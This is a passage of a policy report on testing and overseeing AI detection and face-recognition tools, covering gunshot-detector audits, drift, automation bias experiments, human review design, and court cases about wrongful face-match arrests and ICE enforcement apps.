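Audits of gunshot detectors show that accuracy is hard to establish from field records alone. ShotSpotter, the best-known system, uses microphones around a city to locate sounds that resemble gunfire. An employee of the supplier, now called SoundThinking, listens to each recording and decides whether to alert the police, who then search the area.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556, or 9.1 per cent of all alerts and 10.9 per cent of those with an outcome. SoundThinking objects in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the report audited police use of the tool, not the tool itself, and that the data was incomplete. The company was claiming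 97 per cent accuracy at the time, according to Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021).

New York's figures suggest how such different numbers can describe the same system. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in 2024, sorted the 940 alerts from June 2023. Police confirmed 122 as shootings (13 per cent) and found 47 to be something else, such as firecrackers (5 per cent). For the other 771, they found no evidence either way. If all of those were false alarms, precision was 13 per cent, and if all were real shots, it was 95 per cent. The true figure is probably somewhere between, because someone who fires into the air and takes the cartridge cases away leaves nothing to find. Either way, officers spent about 411 hours on those 771 alerts that month.

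The contract's performance measure made the system look better than the evidence justified. The contract required a score of at least 90 per cent, calculated as alerts divided by alerts plus known misses. In January 2022 Manhattan had 102 alerts and 20 known misses, for a score of 84 per cent. Another 102 alerts for fireworks would have raised the score to 91 per cent. If a fifth of the original 102 alerts were confirmed shootings, the highest share in any month the auditors sampled, the system detected about half of the confirmed shootings that month.

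The record of misses was also incomplete, because the police learned of a miss only if somebody called 911 or a patrol noticed the shooting. The Chicago report cites research in Washington, DC, which found that only 12.4 per cent of shots fired led to a 911 call. That research relied on ShotSpotter's data, so if many of the alerts were false, people reported a larger share of the real shots than that.

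More recent audits suggest that a detector may reduce 911 calls, the only outside check on the shots it misses. The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) found that 911 calls about gunfire fell by about half between 2017 and 2024, while the number of people with gunshot injuries barely changed. Residents may have stopped calling because they assumed the microphones would alert the police. *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026), a brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School that opposes the system, cites a Detroit study which estimated that ShotSpotter cut weekly calls by 42.1 per cent, although they began to rise again the following year. The study also found that only two of nearly 6,000 alerts led to an arrest, but that is a poor measure of accuracy, since police can arrive too late even when the detector is right about a shot.

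Unlike most of the others, Pittsburgh's auditors compared the microphones' alerts with 911 calls. They rated 63 per cent of alerts and 61 per cent of calls "productive", a generous label because it includes cases where police decided that no report was needed. They found that 25 per cent of alerts and 24 per cent of calls were unfounded, so the alerts were about as reliable as residents' calls. Police also set off about 63 per cent sooner after an alert than after a call.

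None of these cities could calculate a true miss rate from its records. They could have measured both misses and false alarms directly by firing test shots and setting off fireworks at recorded times and places.

### Drift and software updates

A tracker's error rates change after an agency starts using it, and engineers call this change *drift*. Lenses get dirty, leaves grow in front of cameras, smugglers choose new routes, and people may use slang that didn't exist when a developer trained its language model. The number of alerts is a poor sign of drift, because a fall could mean that fewer people are crossing or that the tracker is missing more of them.

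The agency can tell these apart by planting cases regularly. Suppose the tower normally misses 10 per cent of walkers and the agency plants 30 a month. It expects three misses a month and investigates when there are seven or more. If nothing has changed, it will investigate needlessly about once every three years. If the miss rate has doubled to 20 per cent, the agency has a 39 per cent chance of noticing in a given month and a 78 per cent chance of noticing within three months. An agency that can't wait three months has to plant more walkers.

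The agency should fully retest the system after each software update, running the same recorded cases through both versions and comparing the results one by one. A new version can find more targets overall and still miss some that the old one found. If the old version found 270 of 300 planted walkers and the new one finds 276, the new version may have gained 18 walkers and lost 12. If all 12 were carrying large bundles, the system has become worse at detecting people who carry them. The agency also has to choose its threshold again, since a score of 55 may not mean the same thing in the new version.

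An update can improve a system's average performance and still leave a serious problem in place. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that after the Police National Database's algorithm was changed in 2021, Home Office tests found seven times as many correct matches, but false positives were higher for women than for men and performance varied by race.

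Staying with old software is risky too. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that when the National Physical Laboratory tested the database's algorithm, police were still using a 2020 version that the supplier had since updated several times. Grother, whose slides for NIST show large gains in face recognition since 2017, lists reliance on a legacy algorithm as a risk. The Home Office says it has bought a replacement with "no statistically significant" bias, according to the AI Incident Database. That result is less reassuring if the test produced too few errors to reveal a bias.

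Essex Police decided to resume its deployments after a software update and a revision of its policies, according to Big Brother Watch's *Essex Police to resume deploying facial recognition following bias risks* (2026). Repeating the Cambridge test with the new version would show whether the update worked. Agencies should therefore keep their test recordings, as the British police did in 2022, and withhold them from suppliers, who could otherwise train on them.

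### Opponents who try to beat the test

The sample sizes above are based on the assumption that future cases will resemble the test cases, but someone trying to avoid detection will look for conditions unlike those in the tests. If a tower detects 99 per cent of walkers in clear weather and 50 per cent in fog, and fog covers one night in 50, it detects about 98 per cent overall. A smuggler who waits for fog still has an even chance of getting through. Agencies should therefore report results for each condition separately and pay most attention to the worst ones that an opponent could choose.

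Opponents can also hide among ordinary traffic, feed a tracker false information, or set off so many false alarms that staff begin to ignore them. To test for this, an agency can give a *red team* the knowledge a real opponent would probably have and ask it to get past the system. *AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for the US cyber defence agency CISA, argues that this work belongs within TEVV. A trick that works once will often work again, so one red team success can justify a repair even if the tracker caught all 300 ordinary walkers. The results don't give an error rate, though, because nobody knows how often real opponents will use the same trick.

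### Checking a language model against its sources

Testers have to break a summary into separate claims because it has no alert to count as right or wrong. For each claim, a checker should read the cited passage and record whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. For example, a model might write that a tanker docked on 3 May and cite a port report that gives 3 May only as the expected date. The citation is real and the date matches, but the report doesn't support the claim.

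This finds false statements but not omissions. To measure omissions, testers can plant documents in the collection, including one that contradicts the others, and see whether the summary mentions it. They can also change the tanker's arrival date in a copy of the report and ask again. If the model still gives the original date, it isn't using the document it cites. Testers should also ask questions that no document answers, since a model that always produces an answer is dangerous to rely on.

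The 3/n rule works here too. If checkers examine 300 claims from 300 different answers and find support for all of them, fewer than about 1 per cent of the model's claims are likely to be unsupported. Ten claims from each of 30 answers would provide weaker evidence, because one misunderstanding can cause many errors in the same answer. A second model can do much of the checking, as long as people check a sample of its verdicts, since both models may misread the same sentence in the same way. Even a perfect score means only that the model reported its sources faithfully, so a summary can pass the check and still be false if an informant lied.

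### The US testing programme

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, sets a general standard for US security agencies, whose AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The table gives the official definition of each term and an example of how an agency might test a border tower for it.

| Term | Official definition: the ability to ... | Possible test of a border tower |
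|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Measure both error rates at the tower's own site |
| Robustness | "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", even ones the system was not designed for | Repeat the test in fog, in snow and with a dirty lens |
| Steerability | "shape the internal behavior of a system to pursue a given set of objectives" | Tell it to ignore cattle, and check that it still detects people |
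| Controllability | "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action" as needed | Cover a camera, and time how long staff take to notice and respond |

The definitions are sensible, but they contain no numbers. A tower that misses 30 per cent of walkers counts as reliable under them if the agency requires no better, so the agency has to set its own pass mark.

The memorandum also ordered the NSA's director, acting for the Pentagon, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard TEVV methods within 120 days, by 3 October. White House officials would then review them before publication, "where appropriate". A test range for national security AI was to be part of a computing roadmap due in early September, if Congress provided the money. Neither the methods nor a working range appears to be public as of early December. The methods may exist in classified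 form, which would help the agencies, but outsiders could not judge them.

Other testing has gone ahead, including on a platform NIST launched in July that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The NSA has a key role in a voluntary programme for testing companies' models, and its deputy director wants the agency to have access to all of them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Such programmes can show what a general-purpose model can do, but not how many people on foot a particular tower misses at night.

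Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, welcomes the new standard but cautions that it is "only as good as the means to verify it". *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, describes a shift from voluntary testing through NIST towards testing inside the security agencies. These agencies have the secret data and know the task, so they can run more realistic tests than a civilian institute. But they are under orders to adopt AI faster, which gives their testers a reason to pass the systems they test. Nguyen wants Congress to fund independent evaluation. That money would be well spent on testers who have security clearances and don't report to the officials buying the system.

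## Organising the human review of alerts

Even a well-tested tracker makes mistakes, and agencies usually count on their staff to catch them. Staff can fail at this in two opposite ways. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to overlook what the machine did not flag. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it is right.

Automation bias can lead to errors of *commission* or *omission*. An officer makes an error of commission if he detains a man because face matching software has misidentified him. Staff make an error of omission if they stop watching a border tower's unflagged video and so miss a walker whom the software also missed. Whole organisations can make such errors too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how accounting software at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful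 prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches, despite substantial evidence that the software was faulty.

How often alerts are right partly determines which mistake is more likely. Only about one in 170 of the Metropolitan Police's alerts was false, so an officer has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. In the traveller example, 111 of every 112 alerts are false, so officials may soon stop taking them seriously. In their 2026 study of military cadets, Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of automation bias when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. When false alarms are frequent, operators trust the alarm less, respond more slowly and sometimes ignore it, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*.

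### Experiments with friendly and enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn studied both biases with a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and taught them to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten more aircraft. Some features were hidden, and participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each aircraft.

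In eight of the nine conditions, participants received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer. These conditions randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it, and whether the recommendation was right. In the ninth condition, participants got no advice and their first answer stood.

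Participants with the least background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience, changed 20 per cent of their answers after AI advice. That share rose to a peak of 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a case of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

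Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, though, because the advice was right about half the time. The share of changes that were improvements is more useful to know. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, those with the least AI background improved their answer in about half of their changes, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. The estimates for experts are shaky because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. The task was also very hard for participants, who averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart would do no worse on average by taking the advice.

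Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who had been to university and were no older than 25. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the other group. By the study's measure, both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time.

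All these percentages are shares of the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The finding on correct advice is harder to interpret. Only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so 45 per cent of all rounds is roughly 90 per cent of the rounds with correct advice. That figure probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and kept it, which isn't aversion. Both groups often kept their first answer, but the results don't show how often they did so out of distrust.

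The cadets also took account of what they heard about testing. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the public changed 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. An agency would want its reviewers to consider testing in this way, although the well-tested advisers in the experiment were no more accurate than the others.

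The study doesn't show that military staff in general resist automation bias. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, so they had less need of advice, and five rounds give only a crude measure of skill to adjust for. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot. West Point also teaches its cadets about AI, and Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment couldn't test for errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something that the AI had failed to flag. Training is therefore a promising way to make reviewers less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but this study provides no evidence that it helps them notice what the AI has missed.

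### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Two accidents show the harm these errors can cause in combat. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are similar air-defence systems, and each can identify aircraft and fire at them with or without an operator's approval. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the Army and the Navy taught their crews to use them in nearly opposite ways.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode, since an incoming ballistic missile leaves little time to decide. Crews trained largely by rote drills and learned to react quickly and trust the system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misidentified two allied aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and the human check failed because an operator confirmed the wrong target.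 A Pentagon advisory board that reviewed the system's performance also blamed its displays, software and operating rules, so automation bias was only part of the cause.

The Navy preferred human decisions and had several qualified sailors work on identifying each radar track, even when the system could do it automatically. The *Vincennes* crew still shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's system showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack.

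It isn't clear that the crew distrusted the system. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected its output, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The two explanations call for different remedies. A crew that distrusts a reliable system needs to learn how reliable it has been, while a crew that misreads it under stress needs a clearer display and more practice under pressure.

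Two accidents can't establish which approach is safer, and both systems have had long periods of successful use. But the Patriot case suggests that agencies should check that operators can recognise a wrong identification before counting their confirmation as a safeguard.

### How well people check face matches

Many alerts call for a calmer judgement, such as whether two photographs show the same person. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 people judge pairs of faces, first alone and then after seeing the answer of software they knew was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Participants were right 65.3 per cent of the time alone and 78.9 per cent with the software's help, so they would have done much better by accepting all its answers.

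The study's counts reveal both biases. Participants switched to the software's answer 1,513 times when it was right, and gave up a correct answer 138 times when it was wrong. They still ended with about 2,100 wrong answers. The software was wrong in only 774 trials, so in at least 1,300 cases they gave a wrong final answer after seeing the right one. Under-reliance therefore cost far more accuracy than over-reliance did. (Participants couldn't look at the faces again before giving their final answer, which probably made good advice harder to recognise.)

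However, agencies employ reviewers mainly to catch the software's mistakes. When participants saw the software's answer, their accuracy on the pairs of faces it got wrong fell by between 31 and 45 per cent. The participants were members of the public, but experience alone may not help much. Passport officers often match unfamiliar faces no better than untrained people, though specially trained facial examiners do reliably better.

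Reviewers do even worse when their target is rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which people missed about 25 per cent of mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50 per cent when only a tenth were. Real threats are much rarer than that among the traveller alerts. If officials dismissed half of the 90 real threats in their queue, the whole process would miss 55 of the year's 100 threats, although the tracker missed only 10.

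An agency also cannot expect reviewers to notice when they are deferring to the software. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found that reviewers relied more on the algorithm when masks hid part of each face, but remained just as confident in their own judgements.

### Designing the review

An obvious remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, because seeing the machine's first is known to sway people. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* found that a "same" or "different" label shifted how similar people thought two faces were, whether they believed it came from a computer or a person. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested measures that make people think before accepting AI advice. These reduced over-reliance but did not end it, people liked them less, and they mostly helped those who enjoy thinking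 hard. Such measures may also fail in some kinds of work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three of them did not reduce bias in judgements of whether psychiatric patients would be violent.

It is also difficult to have reviewers judge an alert before they see the tracker's output, because a reviewer who opens an alert already knows that the tracker flagged it. The agency would have to mix in some cases that the tracker did not flag, hide which are which, and show the tracker's score only after the reviewer has answered. This takes extra time, but it lets the agency count how often reviewers abandon a correct judgement after seeing the score. It also gives staff practice in finding threats that the tracker missed.

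Showing reviewers more information helps them only a little. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, told participants that their face matching software was 95 per cent accurate, 70 per cent accurate or of unknown accuracy, though it was the same software each time. The label made no significant difference to their performance. In another experiment, a similarity score beside the software's answer raised overall accuracy by about one percentage point but did not help people catch the software's mistakes. Mueller and colleagues found that people were equally accurate with a score or a yes-or-no answer, but that the yes-or-no answer made them more likely to declare a match and overconfident on difficult pairs. If an agency has to choose between the two, the score is therefore better.

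Explanations work best when they make an alert easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies (731 participants in total) in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. If a tracker flags a traveller for sharing a phone number with a suspect, the screen should show both original records side by side, so that an official can spot a clerk's typing error in seconds. A paragraph about the traveller's "suspicious network" would be much harder to check.

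Planted cases have better experimental support, at least when reviewers get feedback on them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. A fifth of the real images showed the abnormal cells participants were looking for. Participants missed fewer of these cells when the practice cases they got feedback on contained an even mix of normal and abnormal cells, and when they gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Threats are far rarer among travellers, so the benefit might be larger or smaller in screening them.

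If the officials planted one fictitious threat for every 20 alerts, they would add about 500 cases and 170 hours of work a year, and raise the share of alerts that deserve action from 0.9 to 5.6 per cent. With four reviewers, each would see about 125 planted threats a year, enough to measure a miss rate of around 10 per cent to within about five percentage points. A police force whose alerts are nearly always right should plant false matches instead. In either case, the agency should change the planted cases regularly and tell reviewers the correct answer soon after they decide.

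Rejecting an alert should also take reviewers no more effort than confirming it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took additional effort. If officials can confirm an alert with one click but have to fill in a form to reject it, saving time gives them a reason to agree with the machine. The agency should ask for the same short reason either way. Reviewers should also have a "cannot tell" option that sends the case to a more experienced colleague, because otherwise someone with a blurred photograph has to guess. This last recommendation rests on practical reasoning rather than experimental evidence.

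### Staffing the queue

None of this works if reviewers have no time to do it. At 20 minutes each, the traveller example's 10,090 alerts take about 3,360 hours a year. If a full-time official can spend 850 hours a year on careful review, with the rest going to training, leave and other duties, the agency needs four of them. A second independent opinion on every alert would double that. The choice of threshold makes a much bigger difference:

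| False positive rate | Threats caught by the tracker, of 100 | Alerts a year | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 100,098 | 33,400 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10,090 | 3,360 |
| 0.01% | 74 | 1,074 | 360 |

Moving from the middle row to the top one adds eight threats to the queue and 30,000 hours of review, or about 3,750 hours for each additional threat. That figure would be higher if reviewers failed to recognise any of the eight among 100,000 alerts.

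Alerts also arrive unevenly, which annual totals don't show. An average day brings 28 alerts, or about nine hours of work. If nine arrive in a two-hour morning rush, they take three hours to review, so one official falls an hour behind while passengers wait to board. That official would naturally hurry. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people changed their answers in 17.7 per cent of trials when they saw the faces for two seconds, and in 14.8 per cent when they had ten. The extra reliance on the software mostly helped them, because it was usually right, but such reliance would do harm with a tracker whose alerts are mostly wrong.

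An agency should therefore decide beforehand what to do when the queue grows too long. It can call in more reviewers or temporarily raise the alert threshold. A higher threshold means missing more threats, but the agency will at least have chosen to accept that. Shortening each review hides the problem, because every alert will still be recorded as approved by a person. In the extreme case, a review would last only seconds. Early reports alleged this of Israel's Lavender targeting software, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong.

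### When a human check adds nothing

Adding a person to an accurate machine often makes the result worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI at the task and hurt when the AI was better. The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers newer generative AI and finds a similar pattern. Combinations did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.35 worse than the better of the two. These are averages over very different tasks, and only 171 of the update's 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so they can't show whether human review would improve a particular tracker.

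One exception is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), in which reviewers who used an AI assistant to check whether court cases met a set of requirements generally did better than either the assistant or unaided reviewers. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes. It presumably helps that a reviewer can look up the relevant document, whereas someone comparing two strangers' faces has nothing else to consult.

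This suggests giving people the parts of the work where they can improve the results. *AutoAnalysis* found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the comparison doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. In Kokje and colleagues' experiments, most of the software's mistakes had similarity scores close to the cut-off, so an agency could send cases near the cut-off to its best reviewers and spend less time on the clear ones. Or it could have the software compare faces while an officer checks fingerprints or travel documents, which the software has not seen.

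Reviewing alerts can also do more harm than it prevents. Suppose officials reviewing the 10,090 alerts correctly dismiss 95 per cent of the false ones, sparing 9,500 harmless travellers, but also dismiss 10 per cent of the real threats, or nine people. If missing a threat is 10,000 times as bad as questioning a harmless traveller, those nine misses do as much harm as 90,000 needless interviews. The agency would do better to skip the desk review and question everyone the tracker flags. If flagged travellers would instead be detained for a week, and missing a threat is only 100 times as bad as a wrongful detention, the nine misses do as much harm as 900 wrongful detentions, while the review prevents 9,500. Review is therefore much harder to justify before a mild action than before a severe one.

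Sometimes people should not intervene at all. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 fighters launching from aircraft carriers. The navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. But a launch happens under known conditions, and everyone sees at once whether it succeeded. Few trackers have either advantage, so an agency needs stronger evidence before it removes the reviewer.

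The agency can get that evidence from its planted cases by comparing the tracker's results alone with the results after review. If reviewers approve nearly all the planted false matches, their approval isn't protecting anyone, even where the law requires human approval. The agency should then change the review or stop taking actions that depend on it.

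## Deciding what an alert may justify

A reviewer who confirms an alert has judged that the tracker is probably right. Someone must still decide what the agency may do about it, based on how much harm each response would do if the reviewer and the tracker were both wrong. A confirmed alert can therefore be a good reason to open a file but a very poor one to force entry to a building.

### A ladder of responses

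| Response | Harm if the alert is wrong | What the agency should have first |
|---|---|---|
| Look again | A few minutes of staff time | The alert |
| Open an inquiry | Staff read a harmless person's records, usually in secret | A written reason for believing the alert, and a date for closing the file |
| Question | Delay, embarrassment and some fear | A specific fact about this person that an officer has checked |
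| Search | A loss of privacy that nobody can restore | Evidence from a source independent of the alert |
| Detain | Hours or days of freedom, and perhaps a job | Independent evidence for each fact that the detention depends on |
| Use force | Injury or death | Current evidence from outside the tracker that the person is a threat or, in war, a lawful target, and of who else is nearby |

These are recommendations rather than a statement of the law. US courts, for example, require "reasonable suspicion" for a brief stop and "probable cause" for an arrest, but don't attach percentages to either.

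An agency should normally escalate one step at a time, because each mild response can produce the evidence needed to justify a harsher one. In the traveller example, 0.9 per cent of alerts are correct. If desk reviewers dismiss 95 per cent of the false alerts and 10 per cent of the real threats, 14 per cent of the remaining travellers are threats. If a short interview then clears 90 per cent of the remaining harmless travellers and 10 per cent of the remaining threats, the share rises to 59 per cent. Officials would miss 17 of the 90 threats, but they would detain about 50 harmless people instead of the 10,000 they would hold if they detained everyone flagged.

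The steps also differ in how easily the agency can undo them. Even opening an inquiry may create a record that lasts much longer than the suspicion. ICE's facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, keeps photographs for 15 years, even those that match nobody, according to a DHS document summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. The agency can undo an inquiry only by deleting the file and correcting every copy it has passed on.

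### When two sources are really one

The agency needs corroboration for the harsher responses. A good test of a second source is whether it would have looked different if the alert had been wrong. A fingerprint usually would, but a colleague's opinion of the same blurred photograph might not.

Shared records are harder to spot. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, reports, citing court records from Maine, that ICE's data on a person can feed into CBP's screening at the border. Suppose an ICE officer wrongly records a bystander as a possible threat. Months later, CBP's software flags her at an airport because of that record, and an official questions her and writes a note. The next officer to look her up will find entries from two agencies that both stem from the first officer's mistake.

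A traveller whom the tracker has flagged has odds of about 1 to 111 of being a threat, or a probability of 0.9 per cent. Suppose an independent source is 50 times as likely to implicate a threat as a harmless person. If it also implicates her, the odds rise to 50 to 111, or a probability of 31 per cent. But if someone only copied the tracker's alert into a second record, that record would exist whether or not she was a threat, so the probability stays at 0.9 per cent.

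Agencies should store the origin of each claim with the claim itself, and count origins instead of records. This is especially important when a language model writes the summary, because the model can easily write "five reports indicate" when all five repeat one informant.

### Robert Williams and Detroit's rules

In 2018 somebody stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police ran a poor image from the shop's security video through face recognition software, which returned Robert Williams's expired driving licence photograph as a likely match. A security contractor, who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft, then picked Williams out of a set of photographs. Police arrested him in front of his family in 2020 and held him for 30 hours, as Black Enterprise recounts.

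Williams sued, alleging that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a page by the ACLU, which represented him. Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*.

The contractor's identification of Williams added little to the software's match. The software had searched a huge collection of photographs for somebody who looked like the thief, so the man it found would naturally look like the thief to the contractor too. Suppose a witness picks the culprit from a line-up 70 per cent of the time, and picks an innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time if police found him by means unrelated to his looks. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by seven, raising a 20 per cent probability of guilt to 64 per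 cent. If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom the witness would pick half the time, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.4, and the probability rises to 26 per cent. The police lacked evidence that didn't depend on Williams's face, such as where he or his phone had been that day.

The settlement's police manual, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), forbids an arrest based only on a face match and a line-up. Officers need "additional independent reliable evidence", such as DNA or phone data. They also need an independent reason to hold the line-up, and they may show the photographs only to eyewitnesses.

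Other rules limit when officers can search and what they must disclose. They may use the software only for violent crimes such as robbery and murder, or for the most serious home invasions, so a shoplifting like the one at Shinola would no longer qualify. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on each match. This may catch careless work, but it isn't corroboration, because all three look at the same pictures. Any warrant request must include a report that describes the flaws in the image, any changes staff made to it, and how many other photographs of the same person are in the database. The photograph count is useful because a magistrate has reason to doubt the match if the software matched one old photograph of a man but not several newer ones.

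The settlement also ordered an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face searches from February 2017 to August 2023. Police must tell the prosecutor about any case in which they had no independent evidence. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and an officer who breaks the face recognition rules faces dismissal. Under these rules, some correct matches will never lead to an arrest because police will find no other evidence. That seems acceptable for shop thefts but is harder to accept for a murder, which is presumably why the rules still let detectives use a match as a lead.

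### Face matches and maps in immigration enforcement

Detroit's rules forbid officers to use face recognition on mobile devices or to assess anyone's immigration status, but ICE uses Mobile Fortify for both. Agents had used it 100,000 times by February 2026, according to WIRED reporting summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, and people can't refuse a scan.

A federal case in Oregon contains the most detailed public account of what Mobile Fortify contributes to an arrest. In October 2025, ICE agents in Woodburn arrested a woman whom the court calls M-J-M-A-. An officer photographed her, and the app returned a "similar person". The officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not", according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. A second search returned a different person. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai noted that only fingerprints would have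 made the agents certain.

Two different results for one face are a strong sign that at least one is wrong, and the obvious next check here was a fingerprint scan. But the app's design doesn't encourage that check. According to the DHS document, agents take a photograph first, and the app offers a fingerprint scan if the photograph matches nobody. A person whom the software matches to the wrong record may therefore never get the scan that could clear her. The order of checks should depend on the consequences, and agencies should require a fingerprint or identity document before any detention that relies on a match.

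EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025), from a privacy group and its allies, objects to ICE treating a match from the Mobile Fortify app as definitive. It points out that CBP, which developed the app, checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match. The app's defenders could reply that a correct match to a citizen's record can let an agent end a stop sooner. That is a fair argument for using the app to release people, but not for holding anyone on an uncertain match.

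The agents had come to Woodburn partly because of another tool. Elite, an app that Palantir built for ICE, maps people with an "immigration nexus". An officer testified that this could mean any past contact with immigration authorities, so the map includes lawful immigrants who later became citizens. Its leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". At an apartment complex that one officer had called "target rich", agents saw a man get into a white van. They looked up the plate, found that the registered owner was on a target list, and followed the van without confirming who was driving.

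Each tool supplied only part of what the agents needed to know. Elite indicated where people with immigration records might live, the plate identified the van's owner, and the face app suggested who a passenger might be. To arrest someone without a warrant, immigration officers need reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before the officers can get a warrant. Even a perfect face match can't establish that someone is likely to escape. Suppose agents are 90 per cent sure who a woman is, 90 per cent sure that the person in the matching record is in the country unlawfully, and 50 per cent sure that she would flee. If these doubts are independent, the probability that all three are true is about 41 per cent.

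Judge Kasubhai found that ICE had probably been making warrantless arrests in Oregon without assessing whether each person would flee. His February 2026 injunction requires agents to make that assessment before such an arrest, and requires the government to report on its warrantless arrests every 30 days. The government argued that a January memo telling agents to document the risk of escape had resolved the issue, but Kasubhai doubted that agents were following it. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

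The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California has since reached a similar conclusion about stops, which are a less serious step. Its *Amended Order Granting in Part Stop/Arrest Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued in October, states that agents need reasonable suspicion "particular to that person" before they detain anyone for immigration purposes. A map of neighbourhoods can't provide that, however accurate it is, because it describes an area and not the person in it.

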